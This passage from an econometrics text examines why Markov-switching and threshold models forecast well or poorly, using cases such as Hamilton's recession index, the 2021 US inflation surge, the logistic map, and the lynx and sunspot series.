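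In the simulations, ordinary shocks were the largest source of forecast error one period ahead. At longer horizons, the largest source was mistaking the future regime, which accounted for 40% to 65% of the total. Estimation contributed a stable 10% to 15%, and uncertainty about the current regime contributed almost nothing.

The wide gap between the regimes probably explains much of that last result. The regimes in the exchange-rate models are closer together, so a forecaster would be unsure of the current regime far more often, and the third part would be larger.

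Bessec and Bouabdallah conclude that the failure to predict future regimes explains the poor performance. But much of this error would remain even with a better filter, because a forecaster who knows today's regime still cannot tell when it will end. With ρ at 0.80, knowing the current regime removes 64% of the variance due to regimes one period ahead, but only 3% eight periods ahead. The same unpredictable switches affect the linear model's forecasts, so their large share of the error explains why the two models perform alike at long horizons, but not why a switching model would do worse.

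### Reweighting past observations

To reduce the error from mistaking the next regime, forecasters need information about when regimes will change, such as a leading indicator. They can also improve forecasts without changing the regime probabilities, by weighting past observations better. Boot and Pick (2015), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, derived the optimal weights for a single series, and Cavicchioli later extended them to several.

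Suppose first that the forecaster knows every regime. A sample contains 45 observations from regime 1 and five from regime 2, the means are one standard deviation apart, and the next observation will come from regime 2. The standard forecast is the average of the five, each with a weight of 0.20. The optimal forecast uses a weight of 0.167 for each of the five and spreads the remaining weight of 0.16 over the other 45. This introduces a bias of 0.16 standard deviations but reduces the expected squared error by 2.7%. If the means are two standard deviations apart, the gain is only 0.8%. The gain also disappears as the sample grows.

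With three regimes, the optimal weights can make the switching forecast identical to a linear one. If the next observation belongs to a middle regime, and the other two are equally common and equally far above and below it, their biases cancel. With equal variances, the best forecast is then the plain average of all the data. *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015), a short summary of this research, attributes the poor record of switching forecasts largely to this effect, because most test periods fall in the calm decades after the mid-1980s, which it identifies as the middle regime.

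The explanation can account for only a small loss. If 20 of 100 observations come from the middle regime, using all 100 instead of only those 20 lowers the expected squared error by about 4%. Engel's account of the Louvre accord is similar, because a currency with no drift lies between the rising and falling regimes, where a no-change forecast is hard to beat.

The gains are larger when past regimes are uncertain. Suppose a panel of experts gave regime 1 a probability of 80% in half the quarters and 20% in the rest, and that these probabilities were right. If the regime means are 1 and −1, the series averages 0.6 in the first group and −0.6 in the second. Weighting observations by the experts' probabilities mixes the two groups and gives estimated regime means of 0.36 and −0.36. With an 80% chance of regime 1 next quarter, the standard forecast would be 0.8 × 0.36 − 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.22, but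 the correct forecast is 0.6. The optimal weights correct this by exaggerating the differences between observations. In a large sample of this kind, using them is equivalent to fitting a straight line through the observations plotted against their probabilities and taking its value at 80%.

The example assumes that the experts' probabilities are unrelated to the shocks in the series, but a switching model's smoothed probabilities depend on the observations themselves. If the model is correct and the sample is large, weighting by these smoothed probabilities gives the right regime means, and Krolzig's standard forecast has the lowest possible squared error. The gain over it in practice must then come from small samples, poor estimates or a wrong model.

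Boot and Pick calculate that reweighting reduces mean squared error by up to 11.3% in samples of 100. In simulations that estimate everything from the data, they find a similar reduction when the means are three standard deviations apart and the estimated regimes are unusually uncertain. Regimes that far apart should be easy to recognise, so the estimation may have gone wrong in these samples. When the means are only one standard deviation apart, reweighting raises the error by up to 2%. For US output, they report significant gains over the standard switching forecast and an improvement on linear models.

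Cavicchioli ran similar simulations with two series and two regimes. When only the constants and variances switched, the effect of her unrestricted weights on the mean squared error ranged from a 9% reduction to a 4% increase in samples of 200, and from a 1% to a 17% reduction in samples of 1,000. When the autoregressive coefficients switched too, the error in the larger samples fell to between 5% and 38% of the standard forecast's. A correctly specified switching forecast should be close to optimal with 1,000 observations, so reductions this large suggest that the standard forecast she compared against was far from optimal.

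## Recognising a new regime in real time: US recessions and the inflation of 2021

Recognising a switch that has already happened should be easier than forecasting one, because data from the new regime are already available. If an expansion has a 5.6% chance of ending each quarter and a recession has a 69.6% chance of continuing, the forecast probability of a recession next quarter always lies between those two figures, however clear the evidence about the current quarter. But the estimated probability that a past quarter was in recession can be anywhere from zero to 100%.

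A forecaster still has to recognise a new regime soon enough for that to be useful, using only the data available at the time. Hamilton used later data to date the recessions from 1952 to 1984.

### The Econbrowser recession index

The NBER committee dates recessions by judgement and often announces them late. It announced only in July 2003 that a recession had ended in November 2001. In 2005 Hamilton and the economist Marcelle Chauvet proposed a mechanical alternative, and Hamilton has published its result every quarter since on Econbrowser, an economics blog.

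The index uses only the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the output produced within the country. Growth equals the regime's mean plus a normal shock, with no autoregressive terms. Hamilton, in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*, gives the parameters, which include the two probabilities above. Mean growth is 3.88% a year in expansions and −1.52% in recessions, and the shock has a standard deviation of 3.2 points in both. With these values, a growth rate of y multiplies the odds of recession by

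exp(0.63 − 0.53y)

One quarter's GDP growth is weak evidence of whether the economy is in recession. Of the 45 postwar recession quarters up to the 2005 paper, 19 had positive growth, while 10 expansion quarters had negative growth. Statisticians also revise GDP figures, sometimes substantially. Hamilton therefore waits for the next quarter's release before assessing a quarter. His index for quarter t is P(sₜ = recession | Yₜ₊₁), where Yₜ₊₁ is the history of growth as reported one quarter later. He never revises a published value.

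The first half of 2022 shows how the calculation works. Growth had been strong at the end of 2021, so the filter began the year with a predicted recession probability of about 6%. GDP then fell at an annual rate of 1.6%, which is 4.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, and the probability rose to 22%. In the second quarter GDP fell at a rate of 0.9%, which is three times as likely in a recession. Because the regime could have changed between the two quarters, the second fall multiplied the odds of a first-quarter recession by only 2.2. This raised the probability of a first-quarter recession to 37%, close to the 37.4% that Econbrowser (2022) published.

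Two consecutive quarterly falls in GDP meet a popular rule of thumb for a recession, but not Hamilton's rule. He declares a recession when his index rises above 67% (the 2022 post says 65%) and declares it over when the index drops below 33%. He dates the start to the earliest quarter of the episode for which the model, using all the data available when he makes the declaration, gives a recession probability above 50%. Neither Hamilton nor the NBER declared a recession in 2022, and Hamilton pointed out that unemployment was still only 3.6%.

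The rule implies a delay that we can calculate in advance. Suppose a long expansion ends and growth stays at the recession mean of −1.52%.

| Quarter of the recession | Filtered probability when its figure comes out | Index for that quarter, one release later |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 40% |
| Second | 49% | 72% |
| Third | 71% | 87% |

The index passes 67% when the third quarter's figure comes out, about ten months after the recession began. With these parameters, the average recession also lasts about ten months (3.3 quarters). Waiting for the extra release causes no delay in this example, because the filtered probability passes 67% on the same day.

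### The index against the official announcements

The table compares Hamilton's calls since 2005 with the dates in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*.

| Official turning point | NBER announcement | Date given by the index | Econbrowser announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 2007 Q4 | 30 January 2009 |
| End, June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 2009 Q2 | 30 April 2010 |
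| Start, February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 2020 Q1 | 30 July 2020 |
| End, April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 2020 Q2 | 28 January 2021 |

Hamilton's index signalled the start of both recessions later than the committee did, by two months for 2007–09 and seven weeks for 2020. It signalled their ends earlier, by almost five months and almost six. Its dates agree closely with the official ones, but it was slow to show that a recession had begun. Hamilton declared the 2007–09 recession when it had already lasted 13 months and had five left, and the 2020 recession three months after it had ended.

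The index has given no false alarm since 2005, though two recessions are a small test. Chauvet and Hamilton also simulated the procedure on the figures as originally reported between 1967 and 2004. It found all six recessions and no others, but not always at the right time. It called a recession in November 1979, two months before the official peak, so the call was a false alarm when it was made, although a recession soon followed. It also dated the recession of July 1990 to March 1991 as running from the end of 1989 to the end of 1991.

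The latest reading of the GDP-based recession indicator index is 3.5%, for the second quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) reported it on 29 October, after GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. The index's highest value since the start of 2025 is 11.7%, for the first quarter of that year (Hamilton, *GDP-Based Recession Indicator Index*).

### Four monthly indicators and a common factor

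A quarterly series with a one-quarter delay is slow by design. Chauvet and Piger, in *Smoothed U.S. Recession Probabilities*, instead use four monthly series: payroll employment, industrial production, personal income excluding government transfers, and manufacturing and trade sales, with income and sales adjusted for inflation. These move with the economy, unlike the leading indicators Filardo used to vary the probability of a turning point.

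The model, which Chauvet introduced in 1998, is a switching dynamic factor model. In a simple version,

xᵢₜ = λᵢfₜ + uᵢₜ

fₜ = μ(sₜ) + φfₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where xᵢₜ is the growth of indicator i, measured from its average, and fₜ is a hidden factor common to all four. The number λᵢ measures how strongly the indicator responds to the factor, and uᵢₜ is movement peculiar to that indicator. Only the factor has regimes. If a strike cuts industrial production alone, the model attributes most of the fall to u, but if all four series fall together, it lowers the factor and raises the probability of recession. With four equally responsive and equally noisy indicators, averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise. A Kalman filter, which predicts and corrects a continuous hidden quantity much as the Hamilton filter does a regime, estimates the factor. Each possible history of regimes implies a different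 estimate, as in switching GARCH, and the usual solution is similar: after each month, the program averages over the older regimes.

In a 2008 test on unrevised data, the model identified the ends of recessions faster than the NBER did. Its probability of recession for June 2026 was 0.60%.

The published series needs more careful reading than Hamilton's index because it contains smoothed probabilities, and new data can change its past values. A chart of the series therefore makes old recessions look easier to recognise than they were at the time. A writer at the finance site Pragcap used the series as if it showed real-time readings, and Chauvet wrote to explain that the probabilities were smoothed.

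### The pandemic quarters

GDP fell by 9.5% in the second quarter of 2020, nearly four times the largest earlier quarterly decline in the official series. On the logarithmic scale that the index uses, this is an annual rate of −39.9%, which is 12 standard deviations below mean growth in a recession. Growth in the next quarter was 28.8% on the same scale, almost eight standard deviations above mean growth in an expansion.

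Neither figure is remotely plausible under either regime, yet the index gave a 97.1% probability that the economy was in recession in the first quarter of 2020 and a 0.0% probability for the third. Bayes's rule only compares the estimated regimes with each other. If both explain the data badly but one is far worse, the other gets nearly all the probability. A probability near 0 or 1 therefore doesn't show that either regime fits. The predictive density, the sum that the filter divides by, is a better warning because it falls almost to zero when no regime fits.

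In 2020 the forced choice between recession and expansion gave sensible answers, because a collapse is more like a recession than an expansion. But the index could show only that output was growing again, while Econbrowser's *The COVID recession is over* (2021) notes that GDP at the end of 2020 was still 2.5% below its level a year earlier.

Estimating the parameters on these data causes more trouble, because it would make the filter slower to recognise an ordinary recession. An analyst might add the second quarter of 2020 to the recessions and the third to the expansions, in a sample of about 290 quarters with just over 50 in recession. The second quarter alone would lower the recession mean from about −1.5% to −2.2%. Measured from the old means, the two quarters together would raise the variance of the shock from 10 to about 17. With that variance and the old means, the 1.6% fall of early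 2022 would be only 2.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, instead of 4.4 times.

Maximum likelihood gives an even less useful result. According to Econbrowser's *Record-breaking drop in GDP* (2020), it would put the second quarter of 2020 in a regime of its own. A two-regime model would then group ordinary recessions with expansions. Boldin's higher likelihood peaks showed a milder form of this problem in the 1990s, because their low regime was a brief collapse in output.

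Hamilton stopped re-estimating the parameters and has since run the filter with the values estimated from data through the first quarter of 2020. This keeps the meaning of "recession" stable, but the parameters no longer adjust if average growth or volatility changes. He also considered adding a third regime for the single extreme quarter. That would keep the quarter from distorting the estimates for the other two regimes, but one observation is almost no evidence of how often such a regime occurs or how long it lasts. Modellers can also treat the extreme quarters as missing or give them their own larger variance. If they leave the quarters out, their density forecasts will understate the chance of another such shock.

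### The inflation of 2021

The inflation surge that followed presented a different difficulty, because high inflation in the United States had been rare and was long past. Annualised monthly consumer price inflation averaged 6.93% in 2021. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) tested what forecasters could have predicted from the data up to December 2020. The models used data from January 1960 onwards, as published in January 2021, and forecast all twelve months of 2021 without updating.

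The Markov-switching model was a two-regime autoregression with one lag, whose constant, coefficient and variance all switched. The main benchmark was an ARMA(1,1), which adds the previous shock to a one-lag autoregression. Stevanović also included an autoregression whose coefficients could drift from January 2020 onward, and an average of five machine-learning methods that used about 128 monthly series.

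Four more forecasts relied on selected past periods. One came from the ARMA model estimated only on data from 1973 to 1980. Another used the whole sample but gave more weight to months in which oil prices had grown about as fast as in December 2020. The other two added past errors to the ordinary ARMA forecast, using either the errors from February 1978 to January 1979 or the average errors from 1973 to 1980.

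The RMSEs in the table are calculated from the monthly forecasts, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Average for 2021, % | Monthly RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA, full sample | 3.52 | 4.32 |
| Markov-switching | 3.29 | 4.55 |
| Drifting coefficients | 1.73 | 5.98 |
| Machine learning, average | 3.00 | 4.92 |
| ARMA estimated on 1973–1980 | 6.19 | 2.40 |
| ARMA weighted by oil-price growth | 7.82 | 2.40 |
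| ARMA plus errors from 1978–79 | 6.83 | 3.33 |
| ARMA plus average errors from 1973–1980 | 5.00 | 3.21 |

Every forecast that gave all past data equal weight, or adapted to the latest data, missed the surge in inflation. The model with drifting coefficients did worst because the falling prices of 2020 moved them the wrong way. All four forecasts that drew on the 1970s did better. The one with the closest average, 6.83%, was accurate partly by luck, because its large monthly errors cancelled out. A constant forecast of 6.83% would have had a lower RMSE, about 2.7.

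Professional forecasters also missed the inflation of 2021. Their predictions for 2021 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89% over the year, even though they could update them as new figures came out.

### Why the earlier inflation did not help

Stevanović blames the composition of the sample rather than the form of the models. An ARMA forecast moves towards its long-run mean, which in the full sample is 0.49/(1 − 0.86) = 3.5% and reflects decades of low inflation. Estimated on 1973 to 1980, the same model has a long-run mean of 0.83/(1 − 0.90) = 8.3%. Stevanović found similar improvements with three other linear models, which supports the claim that the choice of sample mattered more than the choice of model.

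A switching model is supposed to avoid this averaging, and the model's sample included the 1970s. But according to Stevanović, the filtered probability of high inflation in December 2020 was negligible, because the recent data all came from the low-inflation regime.

Suppose, for example, that inflation averages 3% in one regime and 9% in the other, and that each month the low regime has a 1% chance of ending and the high regime a 3% chance. A forecaster who knows these figures and is certain that inflation is in the low regime in December would give the high regime an average probability of just under 6% over the next twelve months. The resulting forecast for the year is 3.3%, close to the switching model's actual figure. That is 0.3 points too high if the low regime lasts all year, and 5.7 points too low if the high regime begins at once and lasts all year.

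Such a forecast can be the best available and still be badly wrong for a year. Stevanović cites a model by Hajdini and Kurmann in which people with rational expectations underpredict inflation in this way after a switch if they believe the low-inflation regime is very persistent.

A lack of evidence early on doesn't fully explain the switching model's failure, though. Stevanović also re-estimated the models each month from January to September 2021 as new data arrived. By September the data included four successive months of inflation of 6% or more, yet the switching forecasts were still around 3 to 4%. One possible reason is that the variance switched too, so the second regime may have represented volatile months in general, including months of falling prices, rather than high inflation.

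Results for other price indices also suggest that the estimated regimes were unreliable. For core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy, the switching model predicted 2.20% against an actual 5.34%. For the price index of personal consumption expenditures, a measure similar to headline consumer prices, it predicted 11.24% against 5.96%. A delay in leaving the low-inflation regime would not explain this overprediction.

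### Choosing the regime by judgement

The more successful forecasts relied on the forecaster's decision in advance that 2021 would resemble the 1970s, rather than on detecting high inflation from inflation data. Stevanović argues that signs of high inflation were visible in December 2020: a New York Fed index of supply-chain pressure was four standard deviations above its average, oil prices were recovering quickly, and monetary and fiscal policy were very loose. A switching model could use such signs to adjust its transition probabilities, but the sample contains few moves into high inflation, so their effect is hard to estimate.

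People who remembered the 1970s also expected more inflation. In a New York Fed survey in February 2021, the median expectation for the coming year was 4.0% among respondents over 60 and 3.0% among those under 40. The gap widened to nearly two percentage points by the middle of the year. Stevanović treats this as evidence that people form expectations from the inflation they have lived through, much as a model's forecasts depend on its estimation sample, though older and younger households differ in other ways too.

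To isolate the effect of experience, Stevanović had two language models, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o, forecast from the January 2021 data in the roles of different economists. The average forecast was 3.87% for an economist who had worked through the 1970s and 2.42% for one whose career began in the mid-2000s. Both models were trained on texts written after the surge, so the difference is informative only if that knowledge affected both roles equally.

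Hindsight could also have influenced the choice of period. Of 56 alternative estimation windows, 34 gave an average forecast between 5.5% and 8.5%. The version weighted by oil prices was unstable from month to month because oil-price growth fluctuates sharply. The same approach, applied to the surge of 1979, came within half a percentage point of actual inflation. But inflation rose sharply in both 1979 and 2021, so these tests can't measure how often a forecaster looking for a repeat of the 1970s would have raised a false alarm. Before 2020, when inflation was low, the older respondents already expected inflation to be about half a percentage point higher than the younger ones did.

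## A simple nonlinear process: why linear regimes can miss the pattern

Forecasts of output, exchange rates and inflation can fail because the data are noisy, because the estimates are poor or because the economy has changed. A series that follows a known formula has none of these problems, so any forecast error must come from the form of the model. The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, is such a series:

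yₜ₊₁ = 4yₜ(1 − yₜ)

Biologists use the logistic map as a crude model of a population, measured as a share of its maximum, that grows when it is small and collapses when it is crowded. Starting from 0.2, the series continues 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82, 0.59, 0.97, 0.11. It has no random shocks, so the formula gives each value exactly from the one before.

### A pattern without correlation

Müller (2025), in *On the Performance of Linear Adaptive Filters*, derives a long-run mean of 1/2 and variance of 1/8 for this series, and zero correlation between values at different time steps.

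The zero correlation comes from symmetry. Values of 0.2 and 0.8 both lead to 0.64, and any two values equally far above and below 1/2 have the same successor, and so the same future. The next value rises as the current value increases to 1/2, then falls as it increases further, and the two effects cancel exactly.

A linear autoregression uses only these correlations, so its best forecast is always 1/2, however many lags it has. Its expected squared error is 1/8, the variance of the series. Wingreen (2011) points out in *Time Series II* that the correlations look the same as those of pure measurement noise. An analyst who checked only the correlations would conclude that there was nothing to forecast.

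The cancellation is exact only when the coefficient is 4. Müller notes that the series becomes correlated at lower values, and a linear model can use that correlation to forecast.

Even the true formula can forecast only a limited number of steps ahead, because small errors in the starting value grow quickly. Berliner (1992), in *Statistics, Probability and Chaos*, compares series that start at 0.31 and 0.310001. They stay close at first but soon become unrelated. The gap roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one millionth ruins the forecast after about twenty steps.

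### Two lines instead of a curve

Plotted against the present value, the next value forms an arch that rises from zero to one and falls back to zero. Two straight lines can follow it fairly well if one covers the left half and the other the right. Least squares gives:

yₜ₊₁ ≈ 0.093 + 2.240yₜ if yₜ is below 1/2

yₜ₊₁ ≈ 2.333 − 2.240yₜ if yₜ is above 1/2

When yₜ is 0.2, the first line predicts 0.54, and the true value is 0.64. Over the whole series, the expected squared error falls from 0.125 to 0.0061, so the two lines explain 95% of the variance. This is a threshold model because the forecaster uses yₜ to choose the line.

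Suppose instead that a Markov chain with constant transition probabilities chooses the line. The regime in period t + 1 is the half that contained yₜ, since that half determines which line produces yₜ₊₁. Past data reveal the regimes up to period t. But Berliner notes that the sequence of halves behaves like independent tosses of a fair coin, provided the starting value comes from the series' long-run distribution. All four transition probabilities are therefore 0.5 and the regime persistence ρ is zero, so knowing all past regimes doesn't help predict which line comes next.

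The standard switching forecast gives each line a weight of one half. The slopes cancel, so the forecast is 1.21 regardless of the present value, although the series never exceeds one. When the present value is 0.2, the correct line gives 0.54 and the wrong one gives 1.89. The expected squared error is 0.63, five times the error from forecasting the mean.

Yet this model would fit the data well by the usual standard. Its density forecast has two peaks, one always near the true value. If each line has normal errors with the variance found above, the average log density of the outcomes is about 0.8 higher than under a single normal distribution with the right mean and variance. Maximizing the likelihood would therefore lead to the switching model, despite its absurd point forecasts.

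### If the regimes are not the two halves

The example fixes the regimes in advance, and an estimated model could divide the data differently. Suppose it had four regimes, each defined by the range in which the current value lies:

| Range now | Possible ranges next, 50% each | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.146 | 0 to 0.146, or 0.146 to 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.146 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.854, or 0.854 to 1 | 0.82 |
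| 0.5 to 0.854 | 0.5 to 0.854, or 0.854 to 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.854 to 1 | 0 to 0.146, or 0.146 to 0.5 | 0.18 |

These ranges follow a Markov chain with constant probabilities, and the forecasts are averages of the regime means. These forecasts explain 81% of the variance, provided the filter always identifies the current range. Unlike in the two-line model, yₜ reveals the regime in period t, and that regime helps to predict the next one.

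So the present value can still be useful when transition probabilities are constant, but only through the information about it that the regime captures. A model with enough regimes can capture much of this information, but the four-regime model here has 20 parameters (four means, four variances and twelve transition probabilities) and still does worse than a model with two lines and a threshold.

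### The price of each repair

The logistic map separates two weaknesses that are hard to tell apart in economic data. Even the right straight line cannot follow a curve, and a switching rule that ignores the current value of the series may pick the wrong line, however well the lines fit. The second weakness causes nearly all the forecast error in this example.

Adding lines quickly reduces the error from approximating a curve with straight lines. Four lines, each covering a quarter of the range, explain 99.7% of the variance, and each further doubling of the number of lines cuts the squared error to about a sixteenth. But this works only if the forecaster still uses yₜ to choose the line.

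The present value can influence the choice of line by entering the transition probabilities through the same logistic curve that Filardo used for a leading indicator. With an intercept a of −50 and a slope b of 100 for both starting regimes, the chance of using the right-hand line is 0.7% when yₜ is 0.45 and 99.3% when it is 0.55. As b grows, the curve becomes a step and the model becomes a threshold model. The logistic curve is more flexible than a fixed threshold because the switch can be gradual, or can happen at different values on the way up and on the way down. But only observations near the switching point show how steep the curve is.

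The table counts the parameters of models with one lag and a separate variance for each regime.

| Model | 2 regimes | 4 regimes | 8 regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Markov chain, constant probabilities | 8 | 24 | 80 |
| Markov chain, probabilities depend on yₜ | 10 | 36 | 136 |

Adding regimes also divides the data. With 200 observations and eight regimes, each line has 25 observations on average, and rare regimes have fewer.

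An analyst who knows the shape of the curve needs far fewer parameters. A single quadratic equation, with three coefficients and a variance, forecasts the logistic map perfectly without regimes. But it can fail badly outside the range of the data. If a shock pushed the series to 1.05, the formula would give −0.21, then −1.02, and the values would keep falling toward minus infinity. A wrong line also misses there, but its error doesn't grow with the square of the distance.

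### Canadian lynx

Real series have shocks, and nobody knows the true curve. A standard test series for nonlinear models is the number of lynx trapped each year in the Mackenzie River district of Canada from 1821 to 1934. The numbers rise and fall in cycles of nine or ten years, falling faster than they rise. Analysts usually take logarithms to base 10, so a value of 3 means 1,000 animals.

Ailliot and Pène (2013), in *Consistency of the maximum likelihood estimate for Non-homogeneous Markov-switching models*, compare three ways of switching between two linear equations, each with two lags. In the threshold model, from earlier work by Howell Tong, the regime depends on whether the value two years earlier exceeded 3.15, or about 1,400 animals. The other two use a Markov chain, one with constant switching probabilities and one with probabilities that depend on that same earlier value. AIC and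 BIC scores penalise extra parameters, BIC more heavily, and lower scores are better.

| Switching rule | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 9 | −28.3 | −3.7 |
| Chain, constant probabilities | 10 | −0.2 | 27.2 |
| Chain, probabilities depend on the series | 12 | −30.8 | 2.0 |

The chain with constant probabilities scores clearly worse than the other two models, though its equations have the same form. The scores imply that its log likelihood is 13 points below that of the threshold model, which has one fewer parameter. The other two models score similarly, and their ranking depends on the penalty.

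The estimates for the most flexible model suggest why a single threshold is not quite right. The chance of switching from growth to decline passes one half when the value two years earlier is about 3.3, or 2,050 animals, but the chance of switching back passes one half only when that value has fallen to about 2.7, or 530 animals. Few switches occur in 114 years, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the steepness of the growth-to-decline probability curve runs from 4.8 to 176.

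These scores measure fit. *Combining domain knowledge and statistical models in time series analysis* (Lai and Wong, 2006) reports forecasts for 1923 to 1934 from models estimated on the earlier years. Its smooth model lets the coefficients on the two previous years vary gradually with the value two years earlier. Its population model caps how fast lynx can reproduce, and its combined model adds a flexible correction to the population model. The table gives average absolute errors on the logarithmic scale.

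| Model | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, two regimes | 0.073 | 0.112 |
| Smoothly varying coefficients | 0.055 | 0.095 |
| Population model | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Population model with flexible correction | 0.050 | 0.098 |

An error of 0.073 means missing the catch by about 18%, which is good for a series that can fall by half in a year. The smooth model did better, but more than half of its advantage in one-year forecasts comes from 1929. The count two years earlier had been about 1,540, above this version's threshold of 957, so the threshold model used its equation for declining populations and predicted about 260 lynx. Trappers caught 485, and the other equation would have predicted about 540. A model that switches abruptly between equations can make a large error by choosing the wrong one, whereas a model that switches gradually would have predicted something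 in between.

Twelve forecasts are too few to rank the models, and the comparison doesn't include a linear model. Lai and Wong limited the flexible correction to a region around the observed data, because otherwise the predicted population could have exploded or vanished.

### Gains when the threshold model is true

Clements and Smith (1997), in *A Monte Carlo study of the forecasting performance of empirical SETAR models*, generated 1,000 artificial series from each of several published threshold models to compare threshold and linear forecasts on many more observations. One was a lynx model and another described the yearly number of sunspots, which rises and falls in a cycle of about eleven years. The table shows how much lower the mean squared error was for the threshold model than for a linear autoregression.

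| Years ahead | Lynx, true model | Lynx, estimated | Sunspots, true model | Sunspots, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 28% | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 47% | 34% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 18% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 | 11% | 0% | 11% | 9% |
| 20 | 8% | −1% | 10% | 8% |

For forecasts up to five years ahead, the sunspot gains are much larger than in Krolzig's similar experiment with Hamilton's output model, where the estimated switching model reduced the squared error by about 4% one quarter ahead. The sunspot gains at ten and twenty years are not statistically significant.

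A threshold model's form alone does not produce such gains. Clements and Smith ran the same test with a threshold model of US output growth. One quarter ahead, the true model reduced the squared error by 14%, but the estimated model raised it by 16%. They also measured how often the regimes persisted in a way that a linear model could not reproduce. This happened in 61% to 69% of the lynx series, depending on the regime, but in only 16% to 21% of the output series. The lynx cycle is strong enough that a forecaster can tell which regime comes next, even after having to estimate the threshold and the lags.

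As with a leading indicator, forecasts beyond one step require simulation. Clements and Smith averaged 500 possible futures for every threshold forecast.

### Sunspots

The threshold model did less well on the actual sunspot numbers than in the simulations, where the data followed a threshold model. Clements and Smith report that Tong fitted a threshold model and a nine-lag linear autoregression to the numbers from 1700 to 1920 and used them to forecast 1956 to 1979. The threshold model was more accurate than the linear model around the low points of the cycle and less accurate around the peaks. Overall, the linear model had the lower squared error at all but the shortest horizons. The steep rise in 1956 was unusual and may have hurt the threshold model more, but forecasters will sometimes face unusual cycles.

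*A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Statistical Models* (2020) gives a linear model and a threshold model for yearly sunspot counts. The threshold model uses one equation when the count three years earlier was below 32.3 and another when it was above. With the other lags held fixed, each extra sunspot last year adds 1.87 to this year's forecast below the threshold and 0.68 above it. The linear model adds 1.21 in both cases. But the threshold model has 17 coefficients, compared with 10 for the linear model.

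Larger models leave fewer observations per parameter. *Generalized Spectral Testing with Sample Splitting* (2026) fits three regimes with 11, 10 and 10 lags to the 280 sunspot values from 1700 to 1979. The model has 34 coefficients and two thresholds, which leaves about eight observations per parameter. The paper's tests indicate that a linear autoregression is inadequate for the series. The evidence that sunspots are nonlinear is therefore stronger than the evidence that a threshold model forecasts them better.

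Part of the problem may be how analysts estimate these models. Least squares minimises one-step-ahead errors, which is ideal if the model is true. *Feature Matching in Time Series Modeling* (2011) assumes that every model is wrong and chooses the parameters that minimise errors over many horizons together. For strongly cyclical series, it suggests weighting all horizons equally, up to one, two or three cycles. In its simulations with a deliberately wrong linear model, this method reproduced the correlations of the series better than one-step estimation did.

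### Switching between curves

Some series may need both curves and hidden regimes. An animal population might follow one growth curve while its food is plentiful and another after a disease reaches its prey, with nothing in the counts themselves to trigger the change. A switching nonlinear autoregression describes such a series as

yₜ = r(yₜ₋₁, sₜ) + εₜ

where r is a different function of the previous value in each regime and the regimes again follow a Markov chain. If the functions are straight lines, this is the ordinary Markov-switching autoregression. An analyst can choose a formula for each curve, but a wrong formula distorts the regimes as well as the forecasts. The recurrent neural network with regimes is another way to get flexible curves.

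Fermín, Ríos and Rodríguez (2026), in *A Robbins-Monro algorithm for non-parametric estimation of NAR process with Markov-Switching*, estimate the curves without assuming a formula. If the regimes were visible, they could estimate a regime's curve at 0.3, for example, by averaging the values that followed observations near 0.3 in that regime, giving the nearest observations the most weight. Because the regimes are hidden, the algorithm draws a full sequence of regimes, as in Gibbs sampling, moves each curve part of the way towards the averages for that sequence, and updates the transition probabilities. It repeats these steps, moving the curves by smaller and smaller fractions, and averages the curves over all the rounds.

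The same researchers had already proved that the estimates converge to the true curves. The 2026 paper proves that the estimation errors are approximately normal in large samples, so an analyst can put confidence bands around each curve.

The proof that the data can identify the curves requires, among other conditions, a transition matrix of full rank. With two regimes, this means ρ is not zero. The two halves of the logistic map fail this condition because their sequence of regimes behaves like independent coin tosses. The method is unnecessary here anyway, since one curve describes the whole series.

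Fermín and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,000 simulated values from three regimes with very different curves. After 1,000 rounds, it recovered the curves well and assigned 8.4% of the observations to the wrong regime. Classification was hardest where two curves cross, because an observation there fits both regimes equally well.

The estimated transition probabilities make the regimes look shorter than they were. Each regime's true chance of continuing was 95%, for an average duration of 20 periods. The estimates were 91%, 87% and 88%, or durations of about 12, 8 and 8 periods. Wrongly assigned observations probably explain the gap, because each one breaks a long spell into shorter ones. A forecast based on these estimates would switch away from the current curve too soon, even if the curve itself were accurate. The paper does not test forecasts.

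The method also needs a lot of data. It estimates each point on a curve only from nearby observations, here those within about 0.09 on either side, so the estimates are poor at the edges of the range, where observations are scarce. The analyst must choose the width of this window and the number of regimes. The test used one lag, and with more lags the number of observations near any given combination of past values would fall quickly. The lynx record has only 114 values, and its cycles depend on at least two past years, so it would be far too short for three freely estimated curves.

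The transition probabilities in this model are also constant. Using curves removes the error caused by straight lines, but the current value still doesn't directly affect which curve comes next.

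## Currencies and synthetic series: a recurrent neural network with regimes

Estimating free curves, as Fermín and colleagues did, becomes impractical with more than a few lags. A recurrent neural network condenses the past into a fixed set of numbers and learns a nonlinear rule for using them. Ilhan, Karaahmetoglu and colleagues (2020), in *Markovian RNN*, gave such a network several regimes that follow a Markov chain. They compared it with Hamilton's model, the Kim-Nelson-Startz variance model and Filardo's model on three simulated series and three exchange rates, and their network had the lowest error on all six.

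They blame the older models' weaker results on the linear equations within each regime. Their own tables give little support for that explanation.

### How a recurrent network forecasts

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one period to the next. (The term has nothing to do with regimes.) Write hₜ for the hidden state and xₜ for the latest observation. Then

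hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ)

forecast = Vhₜ

Training chooses the weights in W, U and V. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

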